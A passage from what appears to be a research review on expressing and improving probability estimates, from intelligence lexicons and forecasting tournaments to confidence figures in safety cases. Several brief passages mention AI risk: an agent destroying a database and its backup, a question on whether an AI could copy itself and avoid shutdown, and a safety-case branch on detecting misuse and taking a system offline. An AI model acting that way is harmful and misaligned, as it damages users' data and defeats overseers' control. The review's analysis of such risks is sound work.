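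In the deletion example, the company breaks even at a 0.25% chance of an unrecoverable loss, so the manager should refuse at one in 100 and approve at one in a million. No term on the list, taken literally, could justify approval, because the lowest range starts at 1%, four times the break-even chance.

This objection is weaker against the list's original use. Analysts judging whether a government will start a war can rarely tell a chance of one in 100 from one in a million, so separate terms might only suggest knowledge they lack. But a company with records of many thousands of similar commands can sometimes tell the two apart, and this list would not let it report the difference.

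### Whether readers follow a lexicon

A list can only help if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from real US intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each one, they gave the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability they thought its writer meant. One group saw the words alone. Another could click a link to the list, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

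The researchers compared each reader's range with the official one by dividing the part the two ranges shared by the whole span they covered. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20%. If a reader took the phrase to mean 1% to 15%, for example, the two ranges would share 10 percentage points out of a span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the range |
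|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the list | 39% | 64% |
| Word with a range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had the link opened the list at all, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. Even among them, the average overlap was 44%. A developer who defines "unlikely" in an appendix should therefore expect many readers to use their own definition.

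The overlap figures exaggerate the confusion somewhat, because the measure gives precise answers low scores even when they are correct. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 8% to 12% is within the official range but scores only 27%. Best estimates are a fairer guide, and 59% of them were in the right range without any help, which still leaves about two in five outside it.

In a 2021 study published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, researchers showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States a NATO list of probability words. Some participants saw the list with numerical ranges, such as 10% to 40% for "unlikely" and 60% to 90% for "likely", and others saw it without them. Everyone then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance either that half of them would survive or that half would die, expressed as a word, a word with its range, or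 a range alone.

People who saw only the word gave a median estimate of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had read the list moments earlier. Readers who saw a range did far better, and adding the word to the range made no difference. About 11% of those who saw only the word answered 50% with no margin around it, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. The researchers suspect that these people could not translate the word into a number. When the researchers excluded everyone who answered 50%, the median estimates for both words fell inside NATO's ranges.

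The scenario may have encouraged that answer, because the forecast was about "half" of the civilians, and this was the only proportion in the sentence for people who saw the probability only in words. By contrast, the readers in Wintle's experiment gave "unlikely" an average best estimate of 29%. How badly people misread a word seems to depend a good deal on who they are and what they are reading about.

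Both experiments support putting numbers in the sentence itself, partly because a reader who sees "10% to 40%" can copy it into the answer. Being able to repeat the range is the right test of whether the reader received the message, but it does not show that they can use it. Bracketed ranges can also mislead. In "unlikely (10% to 40%)", the range defines "unlikely" in every report that uses the word, but a reader may mistake it for the analyst's margin of error.

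### Combining several judgements

Decisions often depend on several uncertain steps, and the reader has to combine their probabilities. Suppose a plan succeeds only if four independent steps all succeed, and an analyst calls each step "likely". If each has a 70% chance, the plan has a 24% chance. The official range for "likely" is 55% to 80%, so the plan's chance could be anywhere from 9% to 41%. In the directive's terms, the plan is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, but a reader who has seen "likely" four times could easily think it will probably succeed.

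Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, asked people in four experiments (213, 201, 26 and 343 participants) to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. People given exact figures answered more accurately and consistently than people given words, partly because they were more likely to calculate an answer instead of guessing. The advantage held for both intelligence analysts and other participants, and it remained after accounting for calculator use.

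The last experiment also tested ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80", which were no better than words. This complicates the case for replacing words with ranges. A range can tell a reader what an analyst means, but someone combining several judgements needs a single figure for each, or a computer that can handle ranges.

Readers also combine advisers' forecasts differently depending on whether they are given in words or in figures. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers gave the same numerical probability, people usually stayed close to it. When both called an event "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely", as if the second opinion were additional evidence. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes the same effect for low probabilities, where people combine two forecasts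 of "rather unlikely" into "quite unlikely". Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations but found no strong evidence for any of them, according to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*.

Neither averaging advisers' figures nor treating each verbal forecast as further evidence is always right. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two advisers have separate evidence that would each raise it to 60%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they raise the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If both advisers have the same evidence, the answer stays at 60%. Averaging the figures gives 60% in both cases, which is too low when the evidence is separate. Treating each verbal forecast as further evidence makes people too confident when the evidence is shared. According to Strueder and Windschitl, past research suggests that people often pay little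 attention to whether advisers are independent, although most of that research used numerical forecasts.

In a safety review, the reviewers' opinions are rarely independent. If two engineers have read the same log of 300 clean runs and both call a loss "unlikely", the manager may count the log twice and conclude that a loss is very unlikely. If both had said "0.33%", the manager would probably have kept the estimate at 0.33%. In either case, the manager would do better to ask what each opinion was based on.

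### The advice hidden in a word

"Unlikely" and "a 20% chance" can describe the same probability but draw the reader's attention to different outcomes. A person who hears that rain is unlikely thinks about a dry day, while one who hears of a 20% chance of rain may think about getting wet. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tests how this affects trust in a forecaster.

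In the first experiment, 258 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that the stock "is unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it "has about a 20% chance" of doing so. Others read "is likely" or "about a 70% chance". Participants were told that they had acted on the forecast, and then how the stock had performed. They rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

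When the forecast gave a low chance that the stock would rise and it rose anyway, an adviser who had used a figure kept more credibility than one who had said "unlikely". When the stock fell, as the forecast implied, the adviser who had said "unlikely" kept more credibility. When the forecast gave a high chance of a rise, the format made no difference. A second experiment with 601 people produced the same pattern.

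Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice people infer from the words. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets credit if not buying turns out well and blame if it doesn't. "About a 20% chance" doesn't clearly recommend either choice. In the second experiment, people who read "unlikely" thought it conveyed advice more clearly than probability, and people who read the low figure thought the reverse. Credibility depended heavily on whether the implied advice had worked out. Once the researchers controlled for that, the forecast's numerical error had almost no relation to credibility.

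Participants in this experiment took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average. The adviser's sentence did not contain the word "half", so the wording of the NATO scenario cannot be the only reason people read "unlikely" this way.

The test is limited because both experiments used the same story about a possible gain, and only the numerical version contained the word "chance", which may itself sound hopeful. If the effect also holds for losses, writers could use it to influence a decision without openly making a recommendation they would have to defend. An engineer who wants the deletion approved could write that a loss is "unlikely", which would sound like a reason to go ahead, while one who wants it stopped could write that there is "a 20% chance of loss". Collins and Mandel suggest that experts give forecasts in figures and, separately, advice as well-reasoned arguments, but they did not test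 how readers respond to such arguments.

### How the format changes decisions

Opponents of figures often warn that a guess expressed as "65%" looks like a measurement, and that this illusion of rigour will make leaders act more boldly. Friedman and colleagues tested this prediction on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 1,458 people recruited online.

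One group of 208 officials read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen and support for local forces in Afghanistan. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others as percentages, such as 65%. They rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other 199 officials read only one version of the hostage proposal.

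The officials who saw only the hostage proposal gave it average support of 5.33 when risk was given in words and 4.52 when it was given in figures. Their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with figures. Among the 208 who read all three proposals, figures lowered support for the proposals by only 0.14, which could easily be chance, but raised support for waiting by about 0.3. Among the online participants, figures lowered support by 0.43. Figures did not consistently change people's confidence in their decisions in any sample.

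These results are evidence against the illusion of rigour, at least as a cause of rash action, but they do not show that figures make people reason more carefully. The experimenters replaced "likely" with 65% and "very likely" with 80%, but a review they cite found that people typically put the two terms at 69% and 85%. Readers given the words may therefore have thought the missions had better odds than readers given the figures did. If so, some of the extra caution among readers given the figures came from seeing a lower chance of success, and higher percentages would have reduced it.

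Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that more caution is not always an improvement. The proposals were fictional, and none had a correct answer. A better sign of improvement is whether people respond to differences in risk. Each proposal had an optimistic and a pessimistic version. Among the online participants, the gap in support between these versions was about 1.5 points with words and 1.8 with figures, so those who saw figures distinguished somewhat more sharply between good and bad odds.

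### The objections to figures

Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, argue that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on verbal probabilities. They accept that figures are harder to obtain from analysts and that some readers will misunderstand them. But they think training and practice can reduce those problems, whereas verbal probabilities are inherently vague.

Analysts who avoid figures often say that figures make a judgement look scientific when it is not. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit had this worry when their director, Alan Barnes, introduced figures between 2004 and 2011. Wintle and colleagues recount that the unit wrote its judgements in forms such as "very unlikely (1/10)", partly because its members disliked percentages. Barnes reported that they got used to the figures and paid closer attention to their estimates. He was assessing his own reform,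 but his account and the experiment with officials both suggest that the danger is smaller than analysts feared.

Many readers are bad with numbers, which is another common reason given for putting risk in words, but these readers also have trouble with lexicons. In both lexicon experiments, people who scored lower on a numeracy test departed further from the official ranges. The comparison is slightly biased against words, because the researchers measured understanding by asking for percentages. A person might know what to do about an "unlikely" storm and still be poor at expressing its likelihood as a number.

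Some analysts find figures unnatural to produce, and the evidence here supports them. In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, officials who answered factual and forecasting questions in percentages had Brier scores 13% worse than those who used words. The gap came mainly from the weakest assessors, and overconfidence explained only part of it. This drawback affects the person writing the report, while figures mostly benefit the reader.

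A less respectable motive for using words is to avoid blame, since an analyst can reinterpret "unlikely" after the event. Collins and Mandel found that when an event happened, an adviser who had called it "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had given it a 20% chance, which suggests that words don't reliably protect the analyst.

The most serious objection to using figures is that sometimes nobody has grounds for one. Kent reserved "possible" for such cases, but none of these experiments tests his rule, because the researchers either gave participants a probability to read or asked them a question that had an answer. A developer with no comparable releases to count may be unable to say whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% or 1%. An official who reads "0.1%" will understand it better than "remote", but may be no better informed about the danger.

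### Reasons shown beside a figure

Most real reports give both a probability and some account of the evidence. Nathan Dieckmann, Paul Slovic and Ellen Peters studied this combination in 2009, in two experiments with members of the public. Participants read forecasts, such as the chance of a terrorist attack, with or without a narrative describing the evidence. People at all levels of numeracy could use the stated probability when there was no narrative. When a narrative was included, they used the probability better if they could compare several forecasts side by side. More numerate people found the figure more useful, and less numerate people preferred the narrative.

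A manager usually sees one request at a time, which is the harder condition. A vivid account of how an agent once destroyed a database could therefore outweigh a figure of 0.33%, especially for someone uncomfortable with numbers. But a narrative, unlike a set of arguments, may omit the opposing case and does not show which objections defeat which claims. The experiments also examined how narratives affect people's use of a probability, not whether people decide better when given arguments instead of one.

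The other experiments address that question even less directly. Friedman's officials all read the same background story about the hostage rescue, and differed only in whether they saw each chance in words or in figures. Wintle's readers and Collins and Mandel's investors likewise received the same judgement in different forms. To compare the two methods, researchers would have to give some people only a probability, others only the graded reasons behind it, and a third group both, using cases with known outcomes.

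An experiment using the deletion request should record what information managers ask for, as well as whether they approve or refuse. The officials in Friedman's experiment were more willing to wait for information when they saw figures, but they could not learn from a figure alone what to look for. A manager who reads that nobody has ever restored the backup can order a test restore. None of these experiments measured whether readers given reasons ask for more useful information than readers given a probability.

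## Whether precise figures and structured reasoning make estimates more accurate

The experiments on readers changed only the wording of each judgement, but a manager also needs the judgement to be right. To make judgements more accurate, reformers in intelligence analysis have mainly advised analysts to state exact percentages and to reason by a set procedure. Researchers have tested both, mostly with questions about world politics or invented puzzles with known answers.

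### How much accuracy rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much worse forecasts become when they are rounded to be only as precise as ordinary language. It used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

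All the forecasts had been made in percentages. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the range it fell into and recalculated the Brier score. They did this for the seven official terms in Directive 203, for three levels such as low, moderate and high confidence, and for two categories representing phrases like "we judge that", which convey only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not.

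Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, and nine of them happen. The official term for 90% is "very likely", whose range has a midpoint of 87.5%.

| Scale | 90% becomes | Brier score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact percentage | 90% | 0.0900 | none |
| Seven official terms | 87.5% | 0.0906 | 0.7% |
| Three levels | 83.3% | 0.0944 | 4.9% |
| Two categories | 75% | 0.1125 | 25% |

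For a calibrated forecaster, rounding adds the square of the distance moved, so a small move costs almost nothing and a large one is expensive. The real forecasts followed the same pattern. These are the median increases in Brier score across the questions:

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
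| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that vagueness consistently reduces accuracy, and the losses from the official terms, though small, are too regular to be chance. But for most people, moving from seven well-defined terms to exact percentages improves accuracy by less than 1%. The large loss comes from writing "we judge that" with no indication of how likely the thing is. The superforecasters' percentage losses look dramatic partly because their median score was only 0.032, so a rise of 55% is about 0.02.

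The effect of rounding extreme probabilities depends on who made the forecast. The researchers divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges and rounded each estimate to the middle of its range, so anything up to 14% became 7%. Rounding the superforecasters' most extreme estimates made their median score 32% worse. Among all forecasters, it made the median score 0.5% better but the average 3.4% worse. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters who said 1% or 99% were evidently overconfident. A very low estimate is therefore more trustworthy when the forecaster has a good record.

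The Brier score is also not very sensitive to the small differences in probability that matter most in safety decisions. Suppose the true chance of an unrecoverable loss is 0.1%, and the assessor writes "remote", which the manager takes as 3%, the middle of the official range. On average this error adds only 0.0008 to the Brier score, but 3% is above the company's break-even point, so the manager would refuse a deletion worth approving. A tournament could score thousands of forecasts like this without anyone noticing the problem.

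The study compares fine probabilities with coarse ones. It doesn't test arguments, or forecasters who use words instead of numbers. In the earlier experiment with national security officials, those who answered in percentages scored 13% worse than those who used words. Practice may explain why the two studies' results differ, since the tournament's forecasters each made at least 25 forecasts in a year. People who had an hour's training, worked in groups or answered more questions could make finer distinctions that improved their scores. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

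### Forecasts by working analysts

Tournament forecasters are volunteers, but Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 professional analysts in the Canadian unit where Barnes had introduced numerical estimates. The analysts attached numbers from 0 to 10 to their forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, and the unit removed them before sending out its reports. Outside experts then checked the outcomes.

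The 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency, would have scored 0.24. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the result but questioned how hard the forecasts were. More than half had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and right, and 96% looked less than a year ahead. The best teams in the geopolitical tournament had similar scores over similar periods. Tetlock and Mellers also pointed out that the Brier score treats predicting too much and too little as equally bad, so an analyst whose only mistake was missing a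 world war would have an excellent score.

The Canadian analysts also forecast well in words, so the result does not show that writing numbers made them accurate. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had made in words such as "likely". Translated into numbers, these forecasts were also well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed the whole programme and found that accuracy was high whether or not analysts had used figures, but fell substantially when based on readers' own interpretations of the words. In this unit, then, the main benefit of figures was that they conveyed the analysts' forecasts to readers without losing accuracy.

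An American study, *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012), found weaker results using published text. It used 14 reports from two private publishers and the US intelligence community. Experienced readers estimated the probability that each report implied for each event, and other people judged whether the event had happened. In the 187 cases they could settle, the estimates poorly separated events that happened, which averaged 74%, from events that didn't, which averaged 52%.

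The weak result may reflect what the reports' writers chose to include. Short reports for senior readers leave out obvious forecasts and mostly describe things the writer expects to happen. In this sample, 61% of the implied probabilities were between 70% and 90%. A writer who publishes only forecasts of about 75% can't distinguish well between events that will happen and events that won't, however good their judgement. Calibration suffers less from this selection, and it was almost as good as in the Canadian study. So the weak result isn't good evidence that expressing probabilities in words makes analysts less accurate.

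Lehner and colleagues had more trouble with vague events than with vague probabilities. When two people both reached a verdict on whether an event had happened, they disagreed 21% of the time. One forecast was that outside actors would not be "a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Adding "83%" to that forecast would not have made it much easier to score. In the deletion example, a figure for the chance of "serious loss" can be scored only if the company has said how much loss counts as serious.

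### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Structured reasoning is a separate proposal that need not involve exact figures. The best-known procedure in intelligence work is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from +2 to −2, and remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. Then they add up only the negative ratings and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

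Suppose records have vanished from a company's database, and the suspects are an AI agent and an engineer. Four findings fit the agent very well (+2 each) and one fits it very badly (−2). For the engineer, three findings are neutral, one fits slightly (+1) and one fits slightly badly (−1). ACH counts only the findings that fit badly, so the agent scores −2, the engineer scores −1, and ACH favours the engineer as the culprit.

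A careful analyst could reduce this problem by asking how well the same four findings fit the engineer. For example, if the database log names the agent's account, the analyst should give the engineer a negative rating for that finding. But the procedure depends on the analyst noticing this. Unlike a likelihood ratio, which uses evidence both for and against a hypothesis, the procedure counts only the evidence against it. This is the opposite fault to that of the method that did so badly on the Pathfinder biopsies, which counted only evidence for a disease.

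US and British intelligence manuals recommend analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the British manual describes its version as a way to consider all the evidence objectively. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies adopted techniques like this without testing them, because respected insiders endorsed them, and that some may make analysis worse.

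Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report a randomised trial with 50 British analysts. Half had a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. The others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards. Everyone had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. Bayes' rule, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe, gives these answers:

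| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not help. Nine of the 25 analysts who used it chose Conda, the right answer, compared with eight of the 24 in the other group who gave an answer. ACH has no step for base rates such as the tribes' population shares, and only three of its users took these into account, compared with 13 of the others.

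The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Each analyst's probabilities should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The average error for a single tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH users were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

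A defender of ACH could reply that most of the group didn't really use it. Only five of the 25 followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and most added up the evidence on both sides. The trial is therefore a better test of teaching ACH, which is what an agency needs to know about, than of the procedure itself. Dhami and colleagues doubt that ACH would do better with the messier evidence of real cases. But because the task gave everyone the full list of hypotheses, the trial couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which is where a list of reasons has its clearest advantage over a probability.

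### Correcting and averaging the same answers

The researchers then improved the analysts' probabilities without asking them anything more. They first adjusted each person's four answers as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For someone who had said 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, they would subtract five points from each answer. This adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected sets of answers reduced it to 9. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three people.

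These gains are less impressive than they look, because the researchers applied the same steps to random numbers and the error fell by a similar amount. Averaging moves random answers towards 25% for each tribe, and answering 25% four times gives an error of 13.5 points, lower than the typical analyst's even after correction. Copying the population shares gives an error of 9.5 points, about the same as averaging all 50 analysts' answers. But copying the shares puts the wrong tribe first, while the analysts' combined ranking of the tribes improved as the group grew, so their averages contained some real information.

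*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a structured method based on Bayes' rule. Neither method made people more accurate or helped them deal with overlapping evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less consistent. Correcting the probabilities for consistency and averaging them across people again made them much more accurate.

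The failure of a Bayesian method shows that a correct formula is not enough if people struggle to apply it, but a simpler layout may help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a short lesson in arranging a problem as a tree of counts, after which their probabilities followed Bayes' rule more closely. With this layout, people can work through the earlier example of testing a script on copied data without remembering a formula. Out of 3,020 scripts, 10 are harmful and 3,010 are harmless. The test raises an alarm for 9 of the harmful ones and about 150 of the harmless ones, so only 9 of roughly 160 alarms, or 5.6%, are real.

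### Building a network from arguments

BARD, short for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi, combines structured arguments with probabilities. Nicholson, Azad and colleagues describe it in *BARD* (2020) as a method and an online program for groups with no training in Bayesian networks. Members decide which facts and events matter, draw arrows from causes to effects, and estimate the probabilities for each arrow. They exchange and revise their answers using the Delphi method. The program does the calculations and drafts part of the explanation for the written report.

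A small network for the deletion request shows what this adds. Take the earlier figures of one damaging run in 300 and one backup failure in 100, which give a loss about once in 30,000 runs if the failures are independent. Now someone objects that the agent could destroy the backup too, as happened to Grigorev. The group draws an arrow from the damage to the loss of the backup, and estimates that the agent would destroy the backup in 20% of cases where it damages the data. The chance of an unrecoverable loss becomes

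1/300 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.07%

or about one in 1,400. The objection has raised the risk twentyfold, though it is still below the break-even chance of 0.25%. The 20% is a guess, but an auditor can see it and try another number.

The BARD team's main trial had 256 participants, some in 25 teams using BARD and 58 working alone with ordinary office software. On three invented problems, the BARD teams scored between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. But the teams had both the software and several colleagues, and the trial didn't separate the two effects. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, building networks also helped people who worked alone. All these problems had answers that a Bayesian network could calculate, which favours BARD, but nobody can look up the correct network for the release of a new AI model.

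### What written reasons reveal

Forecasters in tournaments often write a few sentences to explain their figures. In a 2022 study, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse such explanations. The best forecasters compared the question with similar past cases more often, wrote more about the past, and were more likely to weigh conflicting considerations. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's explanations more like those of the best forecasters.

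This suggests a manager can learn something about an assessor's reliability from their reasons before any outcomes are known. An assessor who writes "none of 300 similar scripts did damage, but few of them deleted records" is probably more reliable than one who writes "the agent is very capable". But the finding is a correlation. Good forecasters may write this way because they think well. If so, telling a poor forecaster to mention past cases would improve the explanation more than the forecast. A language model, or an assessor who knows what the manager is looking for, could also imitate the style.

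Some evidence suggests that requiring comparisons helps. In one procedure, experts list past conflicts that resemble the present one, rate how similar each is and use the outcomes to make a prediction. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that this raised accuracy from 32% to 46% in predicting decisions in eight conflicts. That is a small sample, but the procedure requires experts to consider base rates, which ACH leaves out.

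Reading someone else's reasoning may help less. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared intelligence reports with a prediction market, where participants bet on what will happen. Analysts gave their own probabilities before and after reading the reports, and on average the reports did not make them more accurate. When analysts moved their probabilities in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, they tended to be right. As analysts, they may already have known most of what the reports contained, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a well-argued document improves its reader's estimate.

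### Exchanging arguments about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a larger group, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, argue about probabilities. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They still disagreed widely about AI afterward.

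In the institute's more concentrated adversarial collaboration, 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants read, talked and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%.

The discussions did clarify what the two groups disagreed on. When the institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the groups were much closer, at about 40% and 30%, so much of their dispute was about how soon such outcomes could happen. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The most useful was whether an outside evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would close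 only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Nobody knows whether the small shift in estimates was a failure. A side that was nearly right from the start had good reason not to change its estimate, and the early tournament results don't show which side, if either, was nearly right.

### Training, averaging and feedback

The most reliable improvements have come from measures that take less effort than these. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability, base rates and common biases improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years of the geopolitical tournament. In the same tournament, replacing official terms with exact percentages improved scores by about 1%. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, found that members of teams who shared information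 and discussed their reasons were also more accurate. This suggests that reasoning together can help, even though ACH didn't, but team members could also compare their own estimates with several others.

Averaging is useful for judging arguments as well as for probabilities. In *Better Together*, 15 raters graded the reasoning in 64 analytical reports against criteria taken from Directive 203. A single rater's grades were unreliable, even after training, but the average grades of three or more raters were reliable. A company that wants to know how strong a safety argument is should probably have at least three people grade it separately.

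An organisation can use feedback on outcomes to correct a consistent bias. Mandel and Barnes did this for the Canadian forecasts with a formula that moves every probability away from 50%. It changes 75% to 92%, for example, and 10% to 0.8%. The typical gap between stated chances and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They tested the formula on the same forecasts they fitted it to, so it might do less well on new ones. They also warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

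The correction also shows why a method that improves average accuracy can be dangerous when applied to rare, severe harms. The Canadian scale had no point between 0 and 10%, so when Mandel and Barnes moved each corrected figure to the nearest point on the scale, every forecast of 10% became 0%. This hardly worsened calibration, but a manager told that the chance of losing a database was 0% instead of 10% would have no reason to test the backup.

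*Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (Dhami, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) recommends that intelligence agencies routinely track their accuracy. A company that approves hundreds of agent commands a week could do the same and learn within months whether its reviewers' estimates were too high or too low. A developer deciding whether to release a model can train its assessors and average their estimates, but it has too few outcomes to correct those estimates. If all the assessors have overlooked the same hazard, only a new argument can reveal it.

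## How a confidence figure is put on a safety case

A developer that has seen too few outcomes to correct its estimates can still write down why it believes a system is safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long done this in safety cases, and some also calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. They start with their confidence in each piece of evidence and use those figures to calculate confidence in each step of the argument, up to the main claim.

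### The parts of a safety case

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims below it and evidence at the bottom. Barrett and colleagues worked through one branch of a tree for a hypothetical AI system. The branch claims that if the system enabled a new type of cyberattack, the developer would need at most seven days to detect the attack and take the system offline. Three subclaims support this:

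- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

The three periods add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps. Barrett and colleagues state this condition separately, as a sideclaim, which a reviewer can then challenge. Like Toulmin's warrant, the sideclaim explains why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them.

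Bloomfield and Rushby add evidence to the tree in two steps, first stating what was measured and then what the measurement means. For example, a test log may show that the tests exercised a certain share of a program's code, while the safety case needs the claim that the program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that a fault could activate. Inferring that claim from the log requires a theory of testing, which can be wrong even when the log is accurate.

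Reviewers can attach defeaters anywhere in the tree. Barrett and colleagues give two for the seven-day claim. Attackers have used new methods for many weeks before anyone noticed, which weakens the evidence for one-day detection. Managers under pressure to keep a system online have also ignored shutdown procedures, so a successful drill may not show what would happen in a real emergency.

### The product and the sum of doubts

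Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach to safety cases Assurance 2.0. Its earlier versions had two rules for passing confidence upward, both of which assume that the parent claim needs every subclaim to be true. If c is the confidence in a subclaim and d = 1 − c is the doubt:

- Product: confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- Sum of doubts: confidence in parent ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Multiplying the probabilities of the subclaims gives the exact probability that all of them are true if they are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower bound whether or not they are independent, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each is false. For ten independent subclaims at 95% each, the product is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the lower bound is 50%. If the ten subclaims were certain to be all true or all false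 together, the probability that all are true would be 95%.

Both rules depend almost entirely on how many items there are and how doubtful each one is, so two very different arguments can get the same score. An engineer who replaces one vague claim with ten precise ones makes the case easier to check, but also adds ten doubts to the calculation, which can lower the resulting confidence.

Real safety cases have far more than ten parts. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published arguments with an average of 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. If an assessor were 99% confident in each of 110 independent items, the product would be 33%, and the sum of doubts would be 110%, which guarantees no confidence at all. The assessor would need 99.95% confidence in every item to reach 95% overall. Bloomfield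 and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use.

### Logic first, numbers last

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby published a replacement with three stages. Assessors first check that the parent claim follows logically from the subclaims and the sideclaim. They then search for defeaters, and the developer has to answer each one or show that it leaves a negligible risk. Assessors assign probabilities only if the argument passes the first two stages.

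The first probabilities go on the claims that rest directly on evidence. A high figure here can be misleading because it may owe little to the evidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, which uses invented inputs, a program is 98.5% likely to be correct before anyone tests it, and passing its tests raises that to 99.5%. A correct program nearly always passes, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 3. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to check this ratio before they use the 99.5%.

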